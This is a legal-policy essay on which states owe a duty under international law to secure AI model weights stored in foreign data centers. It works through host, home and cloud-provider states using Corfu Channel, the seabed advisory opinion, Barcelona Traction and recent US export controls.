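The operations in question must "affect the rights of" other states, which is hard to show when weights are stolen. International law does not prohibit espionage as such. The Tallinn experts considered that spying on another state's systems violates its sovereignty if the spying stops those systems from working, but copying weights leaves the original running. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a worked example about stolen vaccine research, examines whether taking such data out of another state is an internationally wrongful act at all. The research in that example belongs to the state, whereas weights usually belong to a company, so it is even harder to claim that state A has been injured.

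China's 2021 position instead refers to ICT activities that "undermine national security or interests", without mentioning rights, and extends the control clause to data and information. The loss of a leading model would fit this language more easily. But China didn't specify whose interests it meant, and few other positions in CCDCOE's collection are this broad.

Finally, the operation must "produce serious adverse consequences". According to Jensen, the experts could not define this exactly but agreed that it does not require physical damage or injury. Kreuzer treats economic harm as an emerging category of significant cyber harm and counts the violation of trade secrets among the signs that such harm is grave. The theft of a leading model would probably qualify, because of its cost or what the thief could do with it, but the theft of a model that its developer is about to retire might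 not.

### Powers that only the host has

The practical argument for the host state is stronger than the textual one. Rule 11 of the manual allows a state to enforce its law abroad only with the territorial state's consent or under a specific grant of authority in international law. The experts also agreed that a state has full jurisdiction over data located in its territory, but a few doubted that a state's authority over its nationals abroad extends to the data they create. C's legal power over the copy in the building is therefore less disputed than any other state's.

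C can use this power well before a theft. It can make a security standard a condition of the operator's licence and inspect the building for compliance. Schmitt and Watts give the related example of a state setting technical criteria for internet service providers on its territory. C can also check technicians and guards who apply to work at the site against police and intelligence records that a foreign developer cannot access. These checks matter because the attacks that defeat confidential computing, such as TEE.fail, require someone to spend time next to the server.

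After a theft, C can arrest a suspect before he leaves the country, seize his devices and question his colleagues. State A may well have a law that covers its own nationals abroad, but it cannot make an arrest in C. It also cannot count on C's help, because under Rule 13 of the manual, states have no general obligation to cooperate in investigating cybercrime, though some treaties create one. Without such a treaty, an investigation depends largely on whether the host decides to conduct one.

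The United States has recently given up some of its influence over sites in the UAE. In July 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that Washington had imposed its security conditions through export licences, so those conditions no longer apply where no licence is needed. The article warns that weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The change is only partial. The business news outlet EnterpriseAM reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 will lose their licence-free access on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or persuade the department to extend it. It also reports that the department keeps an export control officer in the UAE. That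 officer works with the Emirati authorities, so even this American presence depends on the host state.

C's power to act does not prove that it has a duty to act. The host-state case bases that duty on C's exclusive right to act. In Corfu Channel, the British navy was able to clear the strait, but the law still left the matter to Albania. When the law gives only one state the right to act, and others will suffer if it doesn't, there is good reason to give that state a duty to act too, because otherwise nobody would have to protect the site.

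### The 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers

Until 2026, defending a data center mostly meant fences, guards and passwords. Missiles and drones became a threat too after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck the Bahrain site for supplying intelligence to the American military, according to EnterpriseAM. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again, Just Security reported.

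In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that purportedly showed the construction site. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

In September, Reuters described the UAE's response, citing six unnamed sources. The UAE would spread most of the planned 26-square-kilometre campus over several sites and build partly underground, and officials were considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign included interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase would continue near the air base with some added protection. G42 did not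 confirm any of this in detail, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan.

These events are good evidence that only a government can protect a data center from missiles. Amazon can move its customers' work to another country, but it cannot shoot down a missile over Bahrain, and OpenAI and Oracle can choose the locks at Stargate UAE but not the air defences around it. A foreign government can provide those defences only if the host lets its forces in. The United States has troops in the UAE on that basis, so the host does not defend the building alone, but it decides which other states may help defend it.

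The strikes are weaker evidence about theft, because a missile destroys a copy of the weights without giving one to anyone. Amazon lost data this way. In September it said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones, EnterpriseAM reported. A developer with copies elsewhere would lose computing capacity but not its model. A strike could still lead to theft indirectly. Firefighters and repair crews enter a building whose doors and cameras may no longer work, and someone has to account for every drive in the rubble. The host's police would have to secure the site during those hours. There is no public sign that anyone stole weights in this way in 2026.

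Protection against missiles can also conflict with protection against thieves. Spreading the weights across several sites means that one strike cannot destroy everything, but it leaves more copies to guard. An underground site avoids this problem because it is harder both to bomb and to enter. A host that owes a duty to secure weights would have to consider both dangers when choosing between these options. Reuters' sources described the UAE's plans only in terms of aerial attack.

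The redesign doesn't show that the UAE believes it has a legal duty, because the Emirati government has obvious reasons of its own. The former American diplomat Daniel Benaim told Reuters that Gulf states had marketed themselves as safe havens for investment, and they need to reassure their partners. The redesign does, however, weaken any future claim that a host has no say in how a private data center is protected.

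### A data center as the target

The strongest objection to the host-state case is that the classic duty covers harm that originates in a state's territory. When thieves take weights from a data center in C, the attack may start in D, which makes C look like a victim. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, on cyber operations against private companies, treats the state where the companies are located as the victim and discusses how it may respond to the state behind the operations. On this view, holding C responsible to A for failing to stop the theft would punish one victim for the benefit of another.

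In Corfu Channel, the court did not require the harm to cross a border. The mines exploded in Albanian waters, and the victims were foreigners who had a right to be there. A developer that places its weights in host state C with C's permission resembles the British ships in that it has brought something valuable into another state's territory and depends on that state's protection. However, the ships belonged to the Royal Navy and were exercising a right of passage that the United Kingdom held as a state. The developer's home state, A, has no comparable right over a company's model in a rented data center unless the two governments have agreed on one.

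In many thefts, C would also be a source. If a technician at the site copies the weights and sends them abroad, the operation starts on C's territory, which satisfies the ordinary duty's location requirement. Even when the thieves work from D, they usually have to send the files out through machines in C. The African Union's position covers wrongful acts that originate from or transit through systems on a state's territory. But most published positions were written with attackers' servers in mind, so a government could reasonably answer that the server the files were stolen from is not a launching point. The rule is therefore much easier to apply to an insider than to a remote hacker.

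Costa Rica's position in CCDCOE's collection suggests another basis for the host's duty. Besides the Corfu Channel duty, Costa Rica recognizes a general obligation to prevent significant harm that originates in a state's territory and affects people or property in other states, even if the activity causing it is lawful. It extends this obligation to harm without physical effects. A data center that holds a dangerous model would then be comparable to a factory that stores poison. C would have to keep the model from leaking, and it would owe this duty to every state that a leak might harm. This is the best answer to the objection for models that could help with mass-casualty attacks. It gives the developer's home state little support when the only loss is commercial, and it rests on one government's position.

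Some duties protect the target directly, such as the African Union's duty to protect people and companies. It covers "legal persons located on their territory", which would include a cloud provider's local subsidiary but perhaps not a developer that has only its weights there. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not members of the African Union. Kreuzer's duty to protect critical infrastructure would apply more widely, and he derives it partly from the harm to other countries when such infrastructure fails. But states define critical infrastructure differently, and C may not include a data center that serves a foreign company's customers.

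The objection therefore defeats a simple reading of Corfu Channel but not a broader one. C's duty is clearest when the thief works inside C, plausible when the leaked model would endanger people elsewhere, and doubtful when a foreign intelligence service secretly copies a commercial model from abroad.

### Machines the host cannot read

Even a willing host may be unable to see what happens in the data center. A cloud customer can encrypt its files and traffic and keep the keys in another country. Officials in C might know that the building uses a great deal of electricity without knowing which models are inside, or that someone is copying one. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm C* explains that, under the voluntary UN norm on territory, states should not be expected to monitor all digital activity within their borders. *Corfu Channel* also seems to favor the host here, because minelaying close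 to a watched coast is much easier to notice than an encrypted transfer.

The objection is strong against a duty to detect a remote theft in progress, but weaker against the duties that suit a host best. C doesn't need to read the weights to check the guards, restrict who may bring equipment inside or make the theft of weights a crime. It can also require the operator to report intrusions. Kreuzer argues that due diligence obliges states to use the information channels they already have and to create some basic ones, such as reporting obligations on private actors. If C never asked the operator for information, it would be partly responsible for its own ignorance.

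C could require an operator to declare how sensitive the weights in a building are. The operator would not have to name the model or hand over a key. The police and the army would then know how much protection the site needs. The declarations would also create a list of targets for spies, so the developer would want to know who in C's government could read them.

A host that insists on inspecting data centers and receiving security reports will find it harder to plead ignorance after a theft. Albania's close watch over the strait counted against it in the same way, because the court concluded that such a vigilant government must have noticed the minelayers. A government that wants to limit its liability might therefore prefer to know less. Data embassies also limit what the host knows, because it agrees in advance not to look inside. A rule based only on what the host actually knew would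 reward this ignorance. The phrase "should have known", which the Tallinn experts and most of the states that accept the duty use in some form, reduces the incentive to stay ignorant but does not remove it.

Corfu Channel is also relevant after the theft is discovered. The court held that a state may have to explain how it used its means of inquiry, and it drew a conclusion from Albania's failure to investigate the explosions when Greece had immediately appointed a commission. Encryption does not prevent a host state from examining the entry logs or interviewing the technicians, so it does not excuse a refusal to do so.

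### A host that wants the weights

The host government may be the party most likely to steal the weights. A government with ambitions in AI has good reasons to want a leading model, and its security services can enter any building in the country. In the UAE, the national security adviser also controls G42, the company that is building Stargate UAE. Jesse Marks, a consultant who spoke to EnterpriseAM about hosting other countries' data, pointed out that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Giving such a government the duty to protect the weights may seem naive. There is no public evidence that the UAE has tried to steal model weights.

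The objection doesn't remove C's legal duty, since states owe many duties that they may be tempted to break. If C's agents take the weights, the home state can complain that C itself acted wrongfully and, as a second ground, that C failed in its duty of protection. The second ground could be more useful. The United Kingdom could not prove that Albania had conspired to lay the mines, because the court demanded a high degree of certainty for so serious an accusation, but it won on the lesser claim that Albania knew about them and did nothing. A home state that suspects C's intelligence service but cannot prove its involvement might succeed in the same way, if it can show that the theft could not have happened without C's knowledge.

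A harder problem is that C may not need to steal the weights. It has full jurisdiction over data on its territory, so it could pass a law that requires the operator to hand over a copy. The duty in Corfu Channel protects the rights of other states, and it is unclear whether state A has any right under general international law that such an order would violate. The developer might refuse, shut down the site or find that the machines cannot release the keys. In those cases, the technical arrangements for custody protect the weights better than the host's duty does. A promise from C not to demand access would fill the gap, but A would have to obtain it in an agreement.

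The host's interests offer some protection in the meantime. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips and other technology. If the UAE seized an American model, it would risk losing that supply, and American companies would hesitate to send the next model. This restraint lasts only as long as the UAE needs American technology more than it wants one set of weights. It also doesn't stop an official from selling a copy for his own profit, in which case the host's police and courts would again have to act.

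## The case for the developer's home state

A developer's government can act before any weights reach a foreign data center. In the four-state example, state A can decide whether the weights may leave the country. Once they are abroad, A can still give orders to the developer, which chose the site, signed the contract with the provider and may hold the encryption keys. Those orders apply even if the host state has no rules for data centers.

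A also gains from the developer's success, through taxes, jobs and sometimes military strength. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the US government wants advanced AI for its own uses, including warfare, while limiting access for foreign businesses and governments. It seems unfair for A to keep those gains and leave other countries with the danger if a model leaks.

These are reasons to want a rule, but international law may not contain one. Nationality gives A the power to regulate its developer, but it may not oblige A to use that power for the benefit of other states.

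The case for the home state is mostly about dangerous models. If a theft only costs the developer money, the loss falls on A's own company, and it is hard to see which other state A has wronged. But if the stolen model helps someone attack hospitals in other countries, those countries have a reason to ask what A did to prevent the theft. The most useful precedent for the home state's duty comes from deep-sea mining.

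### The seabed opinion of 2011

No state governs the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls it "the Area" and treats its minerals as the common heritage of mankind. To explore there, a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, and to get the contract it needs a state to sponsor it. In 2008, the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. Two years later, Nauru asked for legal advice because it feared an accident could cost more than the country could pay.

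The Authority's council replaced Nauru's proposal with three more general questions, which the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). This advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but it explains in unusual detail what a state must do about a company operating outside its territory.

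The convention binds states, not companies, so it relies on sponsoring states to make mining companies follow its rules. A sponsoring state takes on a "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies. According to the chamber, the state fulfils this responsibility by using its power over entities that have its nationality or are under its control. Supporters of the nationality basis want something very close to this for weights. State A would use its authority over the developer to make it meet an international standard in C, where A's inspectors cannot go.

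#### A duty of conduct

The chamber considered it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a company, but unsatisfactory to let the state rely on the rule that private conduct is not its own. It settled on a duty of conduct, which requires the state to make its best efforts to secure compliance. Even if a sponsoring state fails to make those efforts, the claimant must prove that the failure led to the damage. The chamber acknowledged that some victims might not be fully compensated and suggested a trust fund for them.

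If the same rule applied to weights, the injured state would need to show, for example, that A never required the developer to encrypt its weights, and that encryption would have stopped the thieves. This would be hard to prove if a capable intelligence service had carried out the theft, because A could argue that the service would have succeeded anyway.

To meet the chamber's standard of best efforts, a sponsoring state must adopt laws and regulations, back them with administrative measures, keep them up to date, and make the company's obligations enforceable. A contract between the state and the company is not enough, because outsiders may be unable to see it and cannot rely on it against the state. Microsoft's unpublished assurances to the US government about its partnership with G42 would have the same defects if they were the only safeguard.

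The required effort also increases with the risk and with scientific knowledge. The chamber held that a sponsor must act on plausible signs of danger even when the evidence is incomplete. This standard suits AI well because a government may have good reason to worry about what a model could help someone do without being able to prove it. A could meet this duty with light rules for an older commercial model but would need stricter ones for a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software.

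#### Two sponsors, and sponsors of convenience

A company needs more than one sponsor when it has two nationalities, or when it is a national of one state but is effectively controlled by another state or that state's nationals. According to the chamber, the sponsors are then jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can seek full compensation from any of them. Under a similar rule for weights, a developer incorporated in A but controlled by investors from another country would have two home states. The provider's state would not become a second sponsor on this ground, because the provider and the developer are separate companies.

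The chamber also decided that developing countries have the same general duty as other sponsors, because lighter duties would let companies from rich countries set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to escape strict regulation. It warned that such sponsors "of convenience" would endanger the uniform application of the highest environmental standards. However, the precautionary approach may require less of a state with less scientific and technical capability.

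An AI developer could try the same thing by moving its seat, or by transferring the weights to a subsidiary in a country with looser oversight. A rule based only on the place of incorporation would make this easy. The seabed rule makes it harder by also requiring sponsorship from the state whose nationals control the company. However, a small country that attracted a leading developer would owe much the same care as the United States, with far fewer officials able to judge the developer's security.

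### Consent and the missing host

The seabed opinion does not establish that nationality creates a duty. The chamber pointed out that no state has to sponsor its companies, and that under the convention nationality or control is not enough without a specific decision by the state. Article 139, a key provision, mentions companies' nationality and control but not sponsorship. The chamber still read it as referring to sponsoring states, because no company can mine the Area without a sponsor. The sponsoring state also signs a certificate declaring that it assumes responsibility under the convention. No home state is known to have signed anything similar for a developer's weights.

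A defender of the home-state case could reply that an export licence is also a deliberate decision, because when A grants one, its officials have considered the destination and chosen to let the weights go there. But the licence is a permission under A's own law, and A promises other states nothing by issuing it. It would also be odd if licensing alone created the duty, because a government could then avoid it by not requiring licences.

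Another difference between the seabed and a data center is that the Area has no territorial government, so if the sponsor fails to control a mining company, only the Authority can step in. Weights in C are in a country with its own police and courts, which weakens the need for a nationality-based duty but does not remove it. In 2015, the full tribunal applied similar reasoning to fishing vessels in West African waters, where coastal states have their own rights and powers, and held that a vessel's flag state must exercise due diligence to prevent illegal fishing there. The presence of a host therefore doesn't necessarily relieve the home state of its duty, although the fishing duty rests on the same convention as the mining duty.

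The content of the seabed duty is easier to apply to AI weights than its basis. To define the duty, the chamber relied on an International Court of Justice judgment about pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, and on the International Law Commission's articles on preventing harm across borders, neither of which concerns sponsorship. If another rule gave A a duty to secure weights abroad, the opinion would be a good guide to what A had to do.

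One such rule might be territorial. The developer is usually in A when it trains a model and decides where to send it. Under Costa Rica's broad version of the duty to prevent harm from a state's territory, A might be in breach if it let a dangerous model leave for a badly protected site. This argument would not depend on the developer's nationality, so it would also cover a foreign company training models in A. Its weakness is that the harm is remote from A's decision. Someone must first steal the weights in C and use them elsewhere, and C could prevent the theft.

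### Human rights duties for companies abroad

Human rights law gives the home-state case a basis that does not depend on sponsorship. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 24 (2017) on State obligations* interprets the covenant that protects rights such as health, food and work. The committee says that states have obligations outside their territory in situations they may control, and that they must take steps to prevent and redress violations abroad that result from the activities of "business entities over which they can exercise control". It considers this especially important where victims cannot get an effective remedy in the country where the harm occurs.

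According to CGLJ's *States' Corporate Oversight Obligations Extend Beyond Borders, CESCR Concludes*, the comment covers companies based in a state even when they operate abroad. On that reading, A has a duty to control its developer largely because it is able to. If the developer left a dangerous model poorly protected in C and criminals used it to shut down hospitals, the patients' right to health would be at stake, and A would have to explain why it had not required better security.

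As with the human rights duty to protect life, a purely commercial loss would rarely qualify. The covenant also binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the comment has little bearing on US legal duties. Even for members, a general comment is the committee's interpretation and not a binding judgment.

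The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, count against a home-state duty. Principle 2, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 1*, asks states to make clear that they expect companies based in their territory or jurisdiction to respect human rights in all their operations. But according to the commentary quoted in Global NAPs' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction*, states are "not generally required" by human rights law to regulate those companies' activities abroad, nor are they generally forbidden to do so.

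The commentary is six years older than the general comment, and its words "at present" acknowledge that the law could change. "Generally" also allows for a duty under a particular treaty. The two texts can therefore be consistent if members of the covenant owe more than other states do. But one committee's reading of one treaty does not show that every home state must regulate its developers abroad. That claim would need evidence that most states have accepted such a duty since 2011. For the United States in particular, the commentary is the better guide.

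### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States has nevertheless shown how much a home state can do. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration closed the gap in export law that existed when Microsoft and G42 discussed moving weights to the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added the weights of advanced AI models to the list of controlled exports, under the classification number ECCN 4E091.

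The entry covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The Commerce Department used training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that the entry excluded weights a developer had already published. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights, since keeping those secret would achieve little.

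An exporter needed a licence to send the covered weights to any country. The department would normally approve exports to 18 allies and partners, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025)). The UAE was not among the 18. However, companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 could hold weights in most other countries without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met certain security guidelines.

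The rule therefore distinguished between the two ways of "exporting weights" that Microsoft had considered. Microsoft could have placed the weights on its own machines in the UAE under the exception if the site was secure enough. Giving them to G42, which is headquartered in Abu Dhabi, would have required a licence that the department would probably have refused. The company's nationality mattered more than the building's location, as it would in practice under the nationality basis.

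The rule also went beyond nationality, covering closed weights trained in other countries if the developer had used chips that American export law controls. Gibson Dunn said this provision had "breathtaking scope" because few advanced chips are made without American technology, and doubted that foreign developers would learn of the rule or obey it. A French company training a large model in France could have needed permission from Washington to send its own weights to a data center in Brazil.

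Companies were to start complying in May 2025, but the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule. The classification was still unenforced in June 2026, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A sponsor that does not enforce its law would fail the seabed test, which requires both legislation and enforcement. The lack of enforcement does not put the United States in breach, since the seabed test applies to mining, but it does show how easily a home state can stop using a power it still has.

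### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export law against a single American developer, Anthropic. The company had limited its Mythos 5 model to selected organizations and released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. Within days, a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that might let attackers use the model for hacking. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie.

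On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting either model. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the order as covering exports "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". It included "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so the licence requirement extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. It also applied to transfers between companies within a foreign country, which would have covered any copy already in a data center abroad.

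#### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also allow it to send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach a military intelligence service in a country of concern. Lutnick wrote that he feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

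The order stretched both grounds. Mayer Brown notes that the 2025 rule had controlled weights, whereas the letter controlled the models themselves and access to them. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

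An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new application of the law and asked what it meant for other developers (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

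These doubts matter less for weights in foreign data centers. Sending a file of weights from the United States to Abu Dhabi is much more like an ordinary export than answering a question over the internet is. Reddie writes that the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models typically never leave American territory, so only access crosses the border. This is no longer true of OpenAI, whose UAE service needs weights on machines there. A future order that restricted only the movement of weights abroad would probably have a stronger legal basis than the June directive did.

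#### From worldwide shutdown to withdrawal

The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer reports. The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic said the approved organizations were American and run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls remained for everyone else and that nothing changed for Fable 5.

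On 30 June, 18 days after the episode began, the department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that someone would divert the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information on users' citizenship.

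Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, had already asked a judge to strike down the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal removed the restriction Legion was challenging, so the case could end without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

The department withdrew the order without replacing it with a general rule. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could write one later, once it had decided which technical features make a model worrying enough to control. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly created no licensing requirement. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the department's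 June action and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). The department could therefore impose and remove the restriction on its own, without the wider process that usually precedes a rule. The export rules it relaxed for the UAE in July concerned chips.

### Whether power proves a duty

The June directive makes it hard for a home state to claim that it can do nothing about its developers' models abroad. The United States made two models unavailable worldwide in one evening without sending anyone into a foreign building. In the four-state example, A could order its developer to remove the weights from C or to leave a careless provider. The order would work only while the developer controlled the machines or the keys. It would fail for stolen copies, and for air-gapped copies unless the partner cooperated.

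The directive is weak evidence, however, that the United States felt legally obliged to act. Lutnick's stated reason was to keep the models from rival intelligence services, and when he relaxed the order, American organizations got access first. The 2025 rule was likewise meant to protect American security and technological leadership. A government can pursue its own interests and still believe it has a legal duty, but the department did not mention an obligation to other states among its stated reasons.

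Treating power as proof of a duty would also lead to strange results. Under the 2025 rule, the United States claimed power over weights that a French company trained in France on controlled chips. If that power created a duty, the United States would have been responsible to other countries for the security of French weights, and it could have ended that duty by repealing the rule. General Comment 24 is open to a similar criticism if "can exercise control" covers any influence a country has over another country's companies. It is more convincing when A has lasting authority over a company based there.

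There is better support for using A's power to decide how much it must do once another rule gives it a duty. A's knowledge also affects how much it must do, because a home state often knows more about a model than anyone else outside the company. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic showed the US government Fable 5 before releasing it and worked with officials to reduce its risks. If A's experts have found that a model can help attackers break into power grids, A cannot easily claim ignorance after letting the developer keep it at a badly protected site. A home state worried about liability might then prefer not to test models at all, like a host that avoids inspecting its data centers.

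Host states may also be wary of giving A such a duty, because A could use it to justify more orders like the one in June. Legion's Canadian staff lost a work tool, and a hospital in C could lose one it needs for patients. The seabed opinion offers some protection, since the chamber required a sponsor's measures to be reasonable and not arbitrary. A home state can secure weights abroad without cutting off every user overnight, by requiring encryption or limiting where a developer may keep its most dangerous models.

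## The case for the state where the cloud provider is incorporated

One mistake by a cloud provider can endanger weights in many countries, because the provider runs the administrative systems behind its data centers, decides when to install security updates, and employs the engineers who can log in to the machines. In the four-state example, state B, where the provider is incorporated, can regulate the company that manages the machines in state C and everywhere else it operates. State C can inspect only one building, and state A can give orders to only one developer.

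In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret that the company's systems use to certify that someone has logged in. They used it to access email accounts at 22 organizations in the United States and abroad, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. The hackers took email, and a key that gives access to email doesn't necessarily give access to stored weights. But neither guards at the data centers nor the governments of the countries where the data centers stood could have stopped the intrusion.

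The provider also decides who gets remote access and from where. The news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American staff supervised them but often lacked the skills to check the engineers' work. Within days, Microsoft said it would end the practice. C's police can vet the technicians in the building, but not an administrator who works from a fifth country. B has no police there either, but it can tell the provider which employees may have access.

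The case for B is therefore only as strong as the provider's custody of the weights. If confidential computing keeps the provider's administrators from reading the weights, B has less to regulate. If a partner runs an air-gapped machine without the provider's help, B has almost nothing to regulate. The case for B also shares the main weakness of the home-state case, because the power to regulate the provider does not by itself give B a duty to do so.

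### Developers and providers from different countries

The provider state becomes a separate candidate only when the developer and the provider have different nationalities, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft in the UAE.

In February 2024, the French developer Mistral began selling Mistral Large, a model whose weights it had not published, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. This put the weights on machines that an American company administered. If one of those machines was in Sweden, France was the home state, the United States the provider state and Sweden the host state. France could have told Mistral to avoid a careless provider, but the United States was better placed to make Microsoft's headquarters change how it protects its administrators' accounts.

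A developer can also use a foreign cloud provider in its own country. Core42, G42's cloud company, is expanding a data center in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and signed a lease for another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis in May 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. If an American developer ran a model at either site, the United States would be both host and home state, and the UAE would be the provider state.

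If responsibility follows nationality, the UAE would be as responsible for Core42 in New York as the United States is for Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. Yet few people would expect the UAE to prevent a theft in New York, where American authorities have all the powers they need. Anyone who accepts only the American responsibility needs a reason other than nationality, such as the provider's actual role or the strength of the host state's authorities.

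Core42 may also run its American sites through an American subsidiary, in which case the provider there is arguably not Emirati. Whether a subsidiary has its parent's nationality is an old question in international law.

### Barcelona Traction and local subsidiaries

The leading judgment concerns the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, which was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and supplied electricity in Catalonia through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium later brought a claim against Spain on behalf of the company's shareholders, most of whom it said were Belgian. In 1970, the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1. The court reasoned that Spain's measures had affected the rights of the company, which was Canadian.

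The court relied on what it described as the traditional rule, that a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. The court acknowledged that some governments protect a company only if its management or most of its shareholders also belong to their country, but it found that no such test had gained general acceptance. It still noted Barcelona Traction's other ties to Canada, where the company kept its accounts and share register and had held board meetings for many years.

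Large cloud providers often operate abroad through companies incorporated under local law. If such a company holds Microsoft's machines in Abu Dhabi, it is Emirati under the 1970 rule, even if its American parent controls it closely. The provider state, B in the four-state example, is then the same as the host state. A provider could also choose which state owes the duty by choosing which company in its group signs the lease.

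The judgment leaves a little room to avoid this result. The court accepted that the law may look behind a company in exceptional cases, such as when its owners use it to commit fraud or evade legal obligations. In 2006, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, added a narrow exception in Article 9 of its articles on diplomatic protection. A company can take the nationality of the state where both its management and its financial control are, but only if foreigners control the company and it does no substantial business where it is incorporated. The exception could apply to a provider that exists only on paper in a tax haven, but a subsidiary that runs real data centers in C would remain C's national.

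Supporters of the provider state have a better reply, which is that the parent company is still B's national. The parent typically writes the security rules, supplies the software and employs many of the remote administrators. B can regulate all of this without claiming the subsidiary as its national. The CLOUD Act already reaches data abroad through the provider in a similar way. On this view, B would answer for failures in the systems that the parent runs, and C would answer for the subsidiary's own lapses, such as leaving a door unlocked.

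*Barcelona Traction* also concerned a state's right to bring a claim, not a duty to prevent harm. A state may decline to protect its company, and Canada eventually stopped pressing Barcelona Traction's case. The court favoured a single, easily identified state partly because it feared competing claims from every country with shareholders, which would have harmed Spain. That concern is weaker for a duty to secure weights, because the victim of a theft loses nothing if two governments both have to regulate the same provider.

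### Headquarters and ownership

Incorporation is easy to check in a public register, but a company can often change it without moving anyone. American export law now relies more on where a company has its headquarters. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

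A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft is therefore Malaysian under *Barcelona Traction* and, in effect, American under the November rule. The rule applies the same test to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese group cannot escape it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. A headquarters test suits a security duty better than incorporation does, because a group's security policy is more likely to come from its headquarters than from its registered address. But a headquarters can also move, and a company with two large offices can dispute which one is its headquarters.

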